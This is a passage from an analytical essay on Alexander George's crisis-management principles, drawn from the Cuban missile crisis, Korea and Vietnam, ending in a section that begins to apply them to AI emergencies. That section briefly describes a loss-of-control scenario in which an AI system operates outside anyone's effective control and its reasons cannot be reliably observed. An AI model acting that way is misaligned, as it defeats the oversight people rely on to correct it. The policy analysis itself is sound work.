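# Classical principles of crisis management and whether they fit fast-moving AI emergencies

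## What are the classical principles of crisis management?

Crisis management means handling a dangerous confrontation so that a government protects its essential interests without war or catastrophe. Its best-known principles come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, and later at Stanford University, studied how President John F. Kennedy and his advisers chose among their military options during the crisis. In 1967 he turned their reasoning into a list of requirements for using force without losing control of it, which he revised until the early 1990s. These requirements, with additions by him and others, are the classical principles of crisis management.

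George wrote for presidents who faced another government and had days to think. An AI emergency is an acute event in which an AI system causes, carries out or speeds up serious harm and an urgent response is needed. It may allow only minutes to think, and it may not involve an opposing government. How far the principles apply to AI emergencies depends on what each one requires and on what George could assume when he wrote them.

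### The missile crisis in outline

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy heard the news on 16 October and convened a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExCom). The group met in secret for most of a week and weighed three military options: a naval blockade of the island, an air strike on the missile sites, and an invasion. It also discussed diplomatic moves.

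On 22 October Kennedy told the country on television what the aircraft had found, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and announced a blockade, which he called a quarantine. It took effect on 24 October. Soviet ships with military cargoes stopped or turned back, but work continued on the missiles already in Cuba, and several incidents escaped the leaders' control, including the shooting down of a U-2 over the island on 27 October. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey.

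### The lesson of Korea

The argument for the principles starts twelve years earlier with *Presidential Control of Force* (1967), in which George held that the Korean War first showed why a president has to control military operations in detail. Almost half of the paper covers a single autumn.

In September 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, broke the North Korean army with a landing at Inchon. The United States had gone to war to save South Korea, but President Harry Truman's administration now adopted a larger aim, to occupy the North and unify the country. George judged that no vital American interest was at stake in this aim and that officials adopted it casually, encouraged by the victory. At first they meant to pursue it only if the Soviet Union and China stayed out. Truman then discounted Chinese warnings and committed himself more and more to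 the new aim, until it was hard to give up.

On 8 October Truman approved new orders for MacArthur. If major Chinese units appeared anywhere in Korea, MacArthur was to carry on as long as he judged that his forces had a "reasonable chance of success". In effect, this let a general in the field decide how much risk of war with China the United States would take, although it read like a tactical instruction.

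Chinese troops entered the war within weeks, fought several sharp engagements in late October and early November, and then broke off contact. The National Security Council reviewed MacArthur's orders on 9 November and left them unchanged. By the middle of the month the British were pressing for a withdrawal to the narrow waist of the peninsula. Truman's three chief advisers, General Omar Bradley of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Secretary of Defense George Marshall and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, all feared that MacArthur was scattering his forces too widely, but none of them raised it with the president. George, drawing on the political scientist Richard Neustadt, attributed their silence to how each man understood his job. The Chiefs thought changing the orders was a policy question for Acheson to raise, Acheson thought it was a military question for the Chiefs, and Marshall, a former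 Army chief of staff, did not want to meddle in his successors' work. MacArthur set off for the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. The Chinese attacked in full force in the last week of November, starting the longest retreat in American history.

MacArthur had stayed within his orders throughout, and the fault lay in the orders. Truman dismissed him in April 1951 for repeatedly taking his disagreements to the public, not for exceeding those orders. Years later, Truman still defended the practice behind the orders, saying, "You pick your man, you've got to back him up." But he had acted more wisely than that for the rest of the war, when he watched strategy and tactics closely.

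George's conclusion is stricter than the usual rule that civilians command soldiers. A president has to choose the objective and also limit the costs and risks he will accept to achieve it. To set a sensible limit, he must first decide what the objective is worth to the country. He cannot delegate the limit to a commander. He also cannot wait for events to reveal it, because commitments grow after both success and failure. Success at Inchon enlarged American aims in Korea, and after the November defeat many Americans wanted to carry the war into China.

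Close control also has drawbacks. Commanders had long expected to be given the means and freedom to carry out their missions, and they saw political restrictions as interference. Leaders who impose restrictions also risk being blamed for them. Neustadt told a Senate committee that if Truman had halted the advance and the Chinese army had then turned out to be mostly north of the Yalu, Truman would have looked like the man who had robbed MacArthur of a victory.

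### Usable options

Kennedy came to office with a doctrine of flexible, controlled response, under which the United States would match its use of force to the threat instead of relying on the prospect of all-out nuclear attack. In a message to Congress on 28 March 1961, he asked for weapons that civilian leaders could use with deliberation, choosing the timing, scope and targets. George refined the idea by distinguishing gross military capabilities, meaning everything the armed forces are able to attack, from usable options, meaning capabilities that a leader is willing to use in a crisis because they serve the diplomatic aim as well as the military one. Planners have to develop these options from the capabilities, so a country may have abundant capabilities but hardly any usable options.

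The proposed air strike on Cuba is George's main illustration. ExCom members first imagined a quick "surgical" strike to remove the missile sites, and the idea had support among both civilian and military advisers. George drew on the account of Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's close aide, who reported that planning studies then showed a few sorties would not be enough. The attackers would also have to hit airfields, air defences and nuclear warhead stores. Even then, nobody could guarantee that every missile would be destroyed or that none would be fired first. The attack would look like the start of an invasion, and the resulting chaos might well make one necessary.

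The strike also raised political objections. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, said that without a warning it would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse", and the advisers found no workable way to give a warning. The strike would kill Soviet soldiers, which would put pressure on Khrushchev to retaliate. It would also kill Cubans, and Robert Kennedy said in 1964 that an estimate of 25,000 civilian deaths had helped to turn his brother against the plan.

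The blockade looked feeble by comparison. At first it had very little support in ExCom, and Sorensen recalled that it had seemed almost irrelevant to missiles that were already on the island. It was slow, and Soviet crews could make the missiles operational while it lasted. But the navy could begin it without firing a shot, and Khrushchev could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Allied governments and the other members of the Organization of American States would find it easier to support than a bombing raid. Kennedy could also carry it out in separate steps, approving, delaying or bringing forward each one.

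### The seven criteria of 1967

From the published accounts of these discussions George extracted seven criteria for a usable option in a crisis. In his order they are:

1. Presidential control. The president authorises each military step in the sequence. He, or someone to whom he has given the authority, must also be able to watch how the forces carry it out and to alter the plan as political circumstances change.
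2. Clear and appropriate demonstration. What the forces do must show that the president is determined to get the specific thing he has asked for. Nothing they do should suggest that he really wants more than that, or that he will settle for much less.
3. Effectiveness and discrimination. The action must be very likely to succeed in its military task, use fairly small forces, and do little damage to anything except the target. A failed demonstration advertises weakness, and one that hits the wrong target muddles the message.
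4. No push to escalate. The action must not hurt the opponent so badly that he has to hit back at once, whether to prevent further damage or to make up for what he has already lost.
5. Coupling with diplomacy. The president must be able to combine the military action with the messages, consultations and proposals that are meant to bring the opponent round. Some of these go to allies and other governments whose support he needs.
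6. Pauses. The plan must include real breaks in military operations, long enough for the opponent to work out what has happened, take in the proposals put to him and think about them. Other military activity must not drown out the message in the meantime.
7. No impression of large-scale war. The opponent must not mistake a limited action for the first blow of a general attack, because he would then conclude that bargaining was over.

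George called the criteria interrelated, but they also conflict. An attack strong enough to be sure of its target is more likely to force the opponent to escalate, and a pause that gives him time to think also gives him time to finish his missiles. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) surveys George's work on using threats and limited force, together with inducements, to make an opponent stop or undo an action. George came to think that a sense of urgency on the opponent's side was one of the conditions most favourable to success, and pauses reduce that urgency. A leader who follows both pieces of advice has to leave the opponent enough time to decide but not enough to feel comfortable, and no list of principles can specify how long that is.

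### The air strike and the blockade compared

George used the criteria to explain why ExCom discarded the air strike as an opening move and chose the blockade. His ratings, with the criteria numbered as in 1967, come out like this:

| Criterion | Air strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presidential control | No rating | Met |
| 2. Clear and appropriate demonstration | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
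| 3. Effectiveness and discrimination | Failed | No rating |
| 4. No push to escalate | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| 5. Coupling with diplomacy | Failed | Met |
| 6. Pauses | No rating | Met |
| 7. No impression of large-scale war | Failed | Met |

Most of the failures follow from the planning studies. The bombers might have missed some of the missiles, the attack would have killed Soviet troops, and diplomacy beforehand would have given away the plan. The attack would also have looked like the start of an invasion, so it would have been a poor way to demonstrate Kennedy's limited aim of removing the missiles.

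The blockade's column is blank for effectiveness because a blockade could keep further missiles out of Cuba but could not remove any that had already arrived. Kennedy chose it because he could not accept the measures that were better at removing them, and he made up for its weakness with credible threats of further force and a conditional pledge not to invade. The blockade's advantage was that it left him able to do something else the next day.

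George inferred the seven criteria from accounts of ExCom's debates in books by Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, who had both served in Kennedy's White House, and by the journalist Elie Abel. He then applied the criteria to the two options that ExCom had been debating. The blockade was bound to come out ahead, because the criteria came from the people who had picked it. The table is persuasive as an account of why they picked it, but much weaker as evidence that the blockade was the better choice, and weaker still as evidence that the criteria prevent wars.

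Korea is a fairer test because Truman's advisers had no such list. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons (1971) applied the criteria to the weeks before the Chinese offensive. In early November 1950 the National Security Council had recognised that it could no longer unify Korea by force without a wider war, and it had turned towards negotiation. The administration then needed to secure a lull on the battlefield, fit its military moves to its diplomacy, send signals consistent with its reduced aims, and avoid driving the Chinese to escalate. It failed on all four counts by letting MacArthur march north.

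George conjectured that the Chinese may have broken off contact in early November to see whether the shock of their intervention would change American policy, though they may only have been following their guerrilla doctrine, under which troops withdraw after an action. If they were waiting, the Chinese had created a pause, and MacArthur and Washington both misread it as second thoughts or a sign of limited aims. George could not show which explanation was right, or that China would have accepted a compromise. But his reading brings out a condition the criterion's wording omits: a pause works only if the other side recognises it as one. An army that has stopped to negotiate can look very much like one that has given up or is preparing to attack.

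### How the list grew

The 1971 book keeps the seven criteria but reorders them. Pauses move from sixth place to second, and effectiveness falls from third to fifth, with the remark that crisis managers may not always regard it as essential. The book keeps the warning against pushing the opponent to escalate, but adds that since no leader can be sure of avoiding such pressure altogether, he also needs the means to deter the more dangerous kinds of escalation.

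The larger change is a more cautious tone. George and his colleagues had watched President Lyndon Johnson try and fail to coerce North Vietnam from the air in 1965. They worried that some officials had learned from Cuba only that an opponent backs down before a resolute president. The book therefore sets out the principles' limits. Few options satisfy all the criteria, and a long crisis uses them up, so a careful president divides them into smaller steps and takes them slowly. Beyond a certain point, force becomes a blunt instrument again, however refined the planning and technology. Skill in managing a crisis also does not help a government decide whether the stakes justify entering it. George, who had drawn up the principles, gave their critics a strong argument. He suspected that faith in crisis management had a "beguiling effect" on the Kennedy and Johnson administrations and made intervention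 look safer than it was.

Two important ideas in the 1967 paper are not numbered principles in either list. The first is to limit the objective. Kennedy decided at the outset that the missiles had to go and that he would not use the crisis to overthrow Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, although some of his advisers had wanted more and others would have settled for less. The second is to leave the opponent a way out. Kennedy liked the blockade partly because it left Khrushchev one, and the pledge not to invade Cuba gave Khrushchev a concession he could show at home.

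Both ideas became formal requirements in George's later writing, which according to Levy was based on the 1971 chapter. That writing includes *Force and Statecraft*, a textbook with the historian Gordon Craig, and "A Provisional Theory of Crisis Management", George's chapter in the 1991 volume *Avoiding War*. The 1991 chapter puts two political requirements first: a government should limit its objectives in the crisis and the means it uses to pursue them. Seven operational requirements follow. Five carry over from the earlier list, namely top-level civilian control, pauses, coordination of military and diplomatic moves, clear and appropriate demonstrations, and avoiding the appearance of large-scale war. George now justified the last of these on the grounds that an opponent who expects such a war may strike first. He replaced the separate requirements on effectiveness and the push to escalate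 with two others, which call for moves that signal a wish to negotiate rather than to win by force, and moves that leave the opponent a way out compatible with his fundamental interests.

George's 1967 list mainly covered what a president must be able to do with his own forces. By 1991, these changes had extended it to what the other side could accept. George still did not advocate early concessions. According to Levy, he approved of the order in which Kennedy had acted in 1962, first making threats so that Khrushchev would not think him weak, and only then discussing terms.

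### Six principles and what they take for granted

Most of the items on these lists fall under six principles. *Limited objectives* means that a government demands only what its essential interests require, and does not raise the demand when things go well. The standard example of breaking this principle is the US advance in Korea in the autumn of 1950. *Political control* is the power of elected or senior civilian leaders to authorise, monitor, change and stop military or emergency actions. All four are necessary. Truman had authorised MacArthur's advance, and his advisers were monitoring it with growing alarm, but nobody changed or stopped it.

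A *pause* is a deliberate break in the pace of action that gives each side time to assess, communicate and decide. It differs from a delay, which may be accidental and may go unnoticed by the other side. *Graduated options* are measures ordered by severity, so that a leader can raise or lower pressure in steps. George never listed them under that name. The idea comes from Kennedy's preference for starting at a low level that he could step up later. It also includes the criteria against forcing the opponent to escalate and against seeming to start a general war, and the later limit on means.

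A *signal* is an action or message meant to tell the other side what one wants and what one will do. George's requirements for clear demonstrations and for coupling force with diplomacy both concern signals, because a ship on the blockade line and a letter to Moscow have to convey the same meaning. A *face-saving exit* lets the adversary stop without humiliation or damage to its basic interests. The promise not to invade Cuba was one, since Khrushchev could say that his missiles had served their purpose.

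George developed these ideas in what Stein (2008), in *Crisis Management*, called the "highly structured environment of the Cold War". He could therefore take a good deal for granted, including an opponent whom everyone could identify. The photographs of October 1962 showed Soviet missiles, so Kennedy knew whose behaviour he had to change and where to send his demands. Without that knowledge, a government cannot direct its signals or judge what its opponent would find humiliating. Levy notes that George placed much weight on understanding the particular leaders on the other side, including their outlook and their troubles at home.

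ExCom also had six days between the first briefing and Kennedy's speech, and having that time led its members to change their minds about the air strike. Kennedy could then space out the steps of the blockade because ships take days to cross an ocean. George treated pauses as something a president could create by choosing the right military option, which is reasonable when the opponent's next move depends on people who also need time to meet, argue and sleep.

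The principles also assume that forces will obey. This assumption is less obvious because much of the 1967 paper concerns a quarrel between a president and a general, but MacArthur did nothing on the battlefield that his orders forbade. George's remedy for the disaster was to write tighter orders and monitor how they were carried out, which works only if forces do as they are told and report truthfully on what they are doing.

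Finally, the opponent had a leader who could accept terms. Khrushchev could weigh an offer against his other interests and order his soldiers in Cuba to ship the missiles home. If he had lacked the authority to give that order, or had cared about nothing that an American promise could protect, Kennedy would have had no terms to offer him.

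## Did the principles bring the missile crisis to a peaceful end?

Khrushchev ordered his missiles home on 28 October 1962, and neither side had fired a nuclear weapon. That outcome is the main reason people study the classical principles, but a good outcome can follow from a poor method. Historians now know much about the crisis that George did not know when he drew up his list. Some of this evidence makes the blockade look wiser than he could have shown, while much of the rest makes Kennedy's and Khrushchev's control over their own forces look weaker.

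### The evidence George worked from

President Kennedy taped ExCom's meetings, but George wrote long before historians could use the transcripts, so he depended on insiders' accounts. His chapter on Cuba in the 1971 book by George and colleagues relies heavily on *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, for what happened at the blockade line. Robert Kennedy drafted the memoir to help his presidential campaign, according to Morgan (2023), and Sorensen edited it heavily after his assassination in 1968. Morgan adds that the early insider books in general showed a heroic president and his brother making the Soviets back down.

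George wrote in 1971 that the criteria were "evidently in the minds" of Kennedy and his advisers. He also found some of them in the planning for Laos in 1961 and Vietnam in 1965, but added that officials had not stated all of them systematically at the time. A numbered list of the criteria may therefore make ExCom look more methodical than it was. George's own chapter on Cuba gives some support for this, since it shows that ExCom never settled what would follow if the blockade failed. Some members wanted to go straight to an air strike and others wanted a series of smaller steps, and they were still arguing when Khrushchev gave in.

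### What the blockade achieved

Kennedy first decided to take his time. He later said that he would probably not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act within the first twenty-four hours. Intelligence specialists had estimated that the missiles would not be ready to fire for about ten days. But according to the sociologist Andreas Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), the first missiles were already combat-ready when the U-2 photographed them on 14 October, and Soviet crews could have armed them with warheads within a few days. ExCom's week of deliberation was good practice, but it rested on a bad estimate. If the advisers had known this, those who wanted to bomb at once would have had a stronger argument.

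Kennedy then introduced the blockade in stages, as George describes. He announced it on Monday 22 October, waited for the Organization of American States to approve it on Tuesday, and set it to begin on Wednesday. On Tuesday night the British ambassador suggested giving the Soviets more time, and Kennedy moved the interception line from 800 miles off Cuba to 500. The navy had wanted the longer distance to protect its ships from fighters based on the island. When Soviet ships began to turn back on Wednesday, he told the navy to stop nobody for the time being. He let through a tanker, the *Bucharest*, and later an East German passenger ship, both times against the advice of some of his officials. On Friday the navy boarded the *Marucla*. Kennedy had picked it because it was under Soviet charter but had a Panamanian owner and a Lebanese registration, so searching it would not directly affront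 the Soviet Union.

This is the best evidence that a president can apply force in small, controlled steps with pauses between them, though there is some doubt about it. George notes that the political scientist Graham Allison, writing before Robert Kennedy's memoir appeared, thought the evidence suggested that the navy did not obey the order to move the line.

Khrushchev also had help in retreating. On Thursday the UN secretary-general, U Thant, asked him to keep his ships away from the area for a limited time, and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation. Both agreed. Khrushchev had already turned back many of his ships under American pressure, and he could now present this as a favour to the United Nations. The idea for the request may have come from Washington. The night before, an American official had asked Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, to suggest something similar to U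 Thant.

None of this stopped work on the launch sites in Cuba. On Saturday evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles itself unless it received a commitment by the next day that they would be removed. The president had avoided setting a deadline until then. George concluded that careful crisis management had weakened the pressure on Khrushchev, and that the president turned to an ultimatum partly because he feared he was losing control of events. In December, Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet that he had acted on reports, received on 27 October, that Cuba would be attacked within two or three days.

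The principles therefore help to explain why war had not broken out by Saturday. They explain less well why the crisis ended on Sunday, after Kennedy had offered terms and added a deadline. George's criteria covered the terms, as part of coupling force with diplomacy, but not the deadline, which works against the advice to give an opponent time to think.

### Three incidents on 27 October

Kennedy had more reason to fear losing control than he knew. On that Saturday a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba. The commander of Soviet forces on the island had ordered his men not to fire without his explicit confirmation, but he had fallen ill and his deputies could not reach him, so they made the decision themselves. Glaeser attributes their decision to training and exhaustion. Air-defence crews had long trained on the assumption that bombers follow reconnaissance aircraft, and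 these men had been up all night expecting an invasion.

ExCom learned that the aircraft was lost but not who had ordered the attack, and many members thought Moscow had escalated deliberately. In fact, no Soviet leader had ordered it, and political control had failed on the Soviet side. George partly made the same mistake in 1971, when he suggested that the attack might have been a bargaining move to get better terms in a settlement and mentioned an unauthorised local decision only in a footnote. Some advisers pressed Kennedy to use a contingency plan for bombing an anti-aircraft site in reprisal. He refused, though he expected that he could not refuse a second time.

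Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day, on its way back to Alaska from the North Pole, where its pilot had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it once it had left Soviet airspace. The flight had been scheduled beforehand, and nobody had cancelled it. "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. Khrushchev told him the next day that Moscow could have taken the aircraft for the forerunner of a bombing raid.

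ExCom had spent days adjusting the movements of individual ships in the Caribbean but paid no attention to a routine flight that went ahead near the Soviet border. Kennedy had neither approved the flight under the new circumstances nor monitored it, so political control had failed on the American side too. The flight also could have made the Soviets think a general attack was coming, which George's seventh criterion was meant to avoid.

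The most dangerous incident came from an operation that American leaders had planned with some care. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had forbidden the navy to use live ammunition against Soviet vessels. The navy could not radio a submerged submarine, so it was to signal the crew to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which are weaker than real ones. Washington sent Moscow an explanation of the procedure a few days beforehand. By his brother's account, Kennedy asked on Wednesday whether the first exchange could be with "almost anything but" a submarine, and McNamara told him there was no alternative.

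The explanation very probably never reached the submarine B-59. By Saturday evening American forces had kept the boat under water for days, its batteries were nearly empty, and men were fainting in the heat. The practice charges damaged the boat, and the crew thought they were under attack. B-59 then had to surface, against strict orders. According to the men aboard, an American aircraft fired its machine guns when the boat came up. The captain ordered an emergency dive and told his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine group, happened to be travelling on B-59, and he talked the captain out of using the torpedo.

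Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could follow what was happening on the submarine, and historians learned of it only in the 1990s. Control over the torpedo had depended on a few exhausted officers, but signalling had failed first. The Americans had chosen a mild action as a signal and explained it to the Soviet government, but the people on the submarine who had to understand it did not know what it meant.

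The episode also undermines one of George's explanations for Kennedy's success. He thought the navy's harassment of Soviet submarines had probably convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy was determined, and so led him to turn his ships back on Wednesday. He admitted that the details were missing and that the ships might have turned back anyway. But the same kind of operation nearly led to a nuclear attack on American warships three days later. Thirty years afterwards, McNamara said nobody should believe the United States would have refrained from responding to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

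### Why deployment weakened control

Glaeser argues that calling such events accidents understates how predictable they are. In barracks, a military unit works through its official chain of command, with reliable communications and superiors whose approval matters for promotion. Once it deploys for a crisis, its members deal mainly with the enemy and the officers beside them. They hear less from headquarters, worry about survival, and interpret old orders in light of what they see around them. By deploying the unit, the government weakens the conditions that led its members to obey orders, when it most needs them to obey.

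Nuclear weapons make this worse. A government can reserve the authority to use them, but it often has to give crews the physical ability to fire long beforehand, in case it loses contact with them. Glaeser writes that the Soviet submarine crews in effect had this ability once they left port. Kennedy and Khrushchev each believed that the other controlled his forces, so each tended to read a local decision as a strategic one. Kennedy's remark about the stray U-2 shows that he knew his own forces could miss an order, but he and his advisers still assumed that the Soviet battery in Cuba had followed an order from the Kremlin.

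The argument fits the battery and B-59 very well. It fits the U-2 near Alaska less well, because that flight was a peacetime routine that continued after circumstances had changed. A study of one crisis also cannot show how often deployment has this effect. Like Glaeser, Katzenstein (2025) looks below the top level in *The Missiles of 1962* and treats organisational malfunction as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war, with the power to act spread across many layers of both militaries.

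Tighter central control would not fully solve the problem. Glaeser points out that an enemy can paralyse a force that depends entirely on central command. Local judgement created risks during the crisis, but it also prevented disaster. No one in Moscow could have done what Arkhipov did on the spot. Glaeser also describes an American missile crew on Okinawa that appears to have received a launch order. A local commander questioned the order because it did not match the current alert level, and his superiors then withdrew it.

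This creates a difficulty for pauses that George did not discuss. He saw that an opponent could use the extra time to finish his missiles, but a slow crisis also keeps tired, frightened crews in contact with each other for longer. The extra time helped Khrushchev to think, but it left the captain of B-59 less able to do so. He prepared his torpedo on the fourth day of the blockade, after the navy had pursued him for much of it.

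### Luck, and the charge of illusion

Dean Acheson, secretary of state under Truman, had wanted an air strike, and he said afterwards that Kennedy had been "phenomenally lucky" to get the missiles out without one. He thought Khrushchev had lost his nerve and could have kept the missiles by staying calm. George replied that Acheson had left out the ultimatum, the military preparations that made it credible, and the concessions that came with it. He wrote that by Saturday night Kennedy "had earned the remaining luck he needed".

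This is a fair answer to Acheson, who was talking about why Khrushchev gave way, but it does not deal with the incidents of 27 October, about which both leaders knew too little. Kennedy had nothing to do with Arkhipov's presence on B-59. A United States Institute of Peace (USIP) report criticises the standard models of the crisis, including the three in Allison's *Essence of Decision*, for leaving out the unforeseen events that upset both leaders' calculations. This is a little unfair to Allison, since one of his models is about organisations following their routines, but it is a reasonable criticism of how people usually tell the story.

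Other critics object to the confidence that crisis management inspired. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow titled his 1987 book *Nuclear Crisis Management: A Dangerous Illusion*. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Nathan (1992) writes that after the crisis American officials came to believe they could use measured force to bargain without setting off a larger conflict. He quotes McNamara as saying that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, "only crisis management". Nathan contrasts this with the fear of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that war, once begun, would replace policy.

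This criticism applies less to George than to McNamara, because George wrote that by Friday and Saturday the two sides' moves had fallen badly out of step and each found the other's messages hard to interpret. He thought the fear of losing control had helped to end the crisis. He may be right, but that is an awkward defence of a method meant to keep control.

Evidence about the options Kennedy turned down provides a better defence. Glaeser reports that about 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, while the CIA assumed there were no more than a couple of thousand. The troops had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on a battlefield, and the United States knew almost nothing about them, though George, citing a former State Department official, wrote that American intelligence had detected some by the end of the week. The American plan was to bomb the island for several days and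 then land more than 90,000 soldiers. Glaeser has little doubt that Soviet troops would have fired the weapons at the invading soldiers.

This later evidence supports George's case against the air strike more strongly than anything he had at the time. It also tests his criteria better than his original comparison did, because most of it played no part in ExCom's choice or in the accounts he drew the criteria from. The principles probably lowered the risk of war in 1962, mainly by giving Kennedy reasons not to bomb. But the same evidence counts against treating graduated options as a ladder, because the advisers who wanted to move up to an air strike if the blockade failed did not know how much more dangerous the strike would be.

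### The secret part of the bargain

On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second demand, that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The United States had deployed the Jupiters after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in 1957, to restore its allies' confidence in American protection. Fifteen went to Turkey and thirty to Italy, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. By 1962 they were obsolete, and Kennedy had already wanted them out.

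Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade because they thought the NATO allies would stop trusting the United States. Kennedy worried about refusing it, because he could hardly explain an invasion of Cuba once the world knew he could have had this deal instead. He publicly accepted Friday's offer and ignored Saturday's, while Robert Kennedy privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, on the understanding that their removal was not part of the formal settlement. George thought the concessions gave Khrushchev something of real value in exchange, beyond helping him save face, but he did not think they would have been enough without the threats.

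Only a handful of advisers knew about the Jupiter deal. Glaeser reports that Kennedy denied it even to former presidents Eisenhower and Truman. Before publication, Kennedy also saw an article by two journalists, one of them a close friend, that praised his coolness and accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich" because he had proposed a missile trade. Kennedy apparently did not object. Schlesinger twice asked him to correct the story in public, but he stayed silent.

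Glaeser attributes the secrecy to domestic politics. Republicans had made Cuba a campaign issue before the November congressional elections, and both parties competed to look tough on communism. On the eve of the blockade, the Kennedy brothers agreed that the president would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing. George's principle of a face-saving exit concerns the adversary, but Kennedy needed an exit too. Secrecy gave him one by letting him make a reasonable concession without defending it to voters or allies.

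Secrecy about the Jupiters left a misleading example for anyone who had to handle the next crisis. Without them, the settlement looked much more like a simple surrender to American strength. George's 1967 paper mentions the pledge not to invade Cuba but omits Turkey. He could include the Jupiters in 1971 because Robert Kennedy's memoir had by then revealed their part in the settlement, and he warned readers not to treat the case as a success for threats alone.

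By that time, the lesson may already have influenced policy. George and colleagues thought that some officials' faith in resolve might well have contributed to the decision to bomb North Vietnam. It is impossible to say how much of that faith came from the secrecy, because people who wanted to believe in resolve alone also overlooked the pledge not to invade, which was public from the start.

### Vietnam in 1965

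George himself cites Vietnam as an example of the method failing. It is a harder case for the principles than Korea because, according to George and colleagues, Johnson recognised the importance of the criteria and tried to manage the conflict by them.

In early 1965 the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were winning. Johnson began bombing North Vietnam, partly to make its government in Hanoi stop helping them. William Simons, who wrote the book's chapter on the campaign, found that the number of sorties increased with each raid in March and that the targets moved gradually north. But officials would not say what Hanoi had to do to stop the bombing. They set no deadline and never explicitly threatened the North's industry. They feared that an ultimatum would provoke the communist governments and that any hint of compromise would dishearten their South Vietnamese ally.

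In April Johnson offered talks without preconditions. In May he paused the bombing. He had earlier asked Hanoi to end its support for the Viet Cong, but by then he seemed to be asking it only to negotiate. By July he was committed to sending large numbers of ground troops.

Johnson met some of the criteria reasonably well. He raised the pressure in steps, and the bombing did not bring on a general war with China or the Soviet Union. But the signals were poor, and the bombing was poorly coordinated with diplomacy. Simons notes that a North Vietnamese newspaper had ruled out negotiations by 18 March, before Washington decided to make its offer. He attributes some of the confusion to a conflict between managing the crisis and coercing the opponent, because diplomacy moved too slowly to keep pace with the bombing.

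George thought Johnson's more basic mistake was his objective. He compared Vietnam with Laos in 1961, another civil war in which the side Washington backed was losing. Kennedy gave up on winning there, settled for a neutral Laos, and asked the communist side only for a ceasefire before negotiations. He backed this modest request with a credible threat to intervene. Johnson still aimed to win in South Vietnam, so he was in effect asking Hanoi to abandon its allies when they were close to victory. This was a much larger demand than Kennedy's, and Johnson backed it with a vaguer threat.

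George called this use of threats and limited force coercive diplomacy, and he drew the conditions for it from these cases. The publisher's summary of the 1971 book by George and colleagues reduces them to urgency, motivation and timing, which were present in 1962 and absent in 1965. The chapter on Cuba is more specific. The opponent must believe that the other side is determined and that time is short. Giving in, with any concessions on offer, must look better to him than the threatened punishment. Serious bargaining should begin only after he has understood the threat, and the concessions should come before the fighting has hardened him against any settlement.

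Kennedy had unusual help, because the launch sites were nearing completion, which created urgency, and Khrushchev himself proposed the terms. In the second edition of their book, George and colleagues added a warning that a weaker state may care more about the stakes than a stronger one does, and may call the stronger state's bluff.

A leader can rarely check these conditions in advance. Hanoi's determination is obvious now because Hanoi did not give in. In October 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a blockade could ever move Khrushchev, and George found almost no sign in the accounts he had that ExCom had discussed whether the Soviet leaders were able to retreat. Kennedy assumed that Khrushchev was rational and would change course if he had enough time and saw enough determination. He was right, but Johnson's advisers made much the same assumption about Hanoi and were wrong.

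## How do AI emergencies differ from the crises of the Cold War?

Kennedy knew who had put the missiles in Cuba, had several days to think, and faced a leader who could order their removal. Leaders in an AI emergency may lack any of these advantages, but seldom all of them. Which ones they lack depends on the kind of emergency, which may be a military clash sped up by AI, a large cyberattack carried out with AI, a loss of control (an AI system operating outside anyone's effective control), or the discovery that a new system has a dangerous capability.

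### Four kinds of emergency

| Kind | Pace | Other party | What can be observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military clash sped up by AI | Minutes or less for single moves, days for the political dispute | A known government | Forces and their movements, but not whether a person or a machine chose them |
| Large cyberattack carried out with AI | Hours to days for each network | A state or criminal group, often unidentified at first | Damage and computer logs, which may not reveal the attacker |
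| Loss of control | Often slow and unnoticed, then hours or days | No hostile government, though a developer may be responsible | The system's actions, but not reliably its reasons |
| Discovery of a dangerous capability | Weeks or months | No opponent yet, only the developer and whoever might copy or steal the system | Test results, which the developer sees first |

The military clash is closest to what George had in mind, since two governments confront each other and each knows who the other is. But software now finds targets, recommends responses or steers weapons, so some moves come too fast for a person to judge each one. A mild version of this occurred in Steel Knight 2025, a United States Marine Corps exercise. The defence analyst Robbin Laird reports in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (2026) that AI decision aids, autonomous systems and digital links between units are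 already speeding up the Marines' decisions enough to strain their command structure. Marines told him how hard it is to stop and think when an adversary can exploit any pause.

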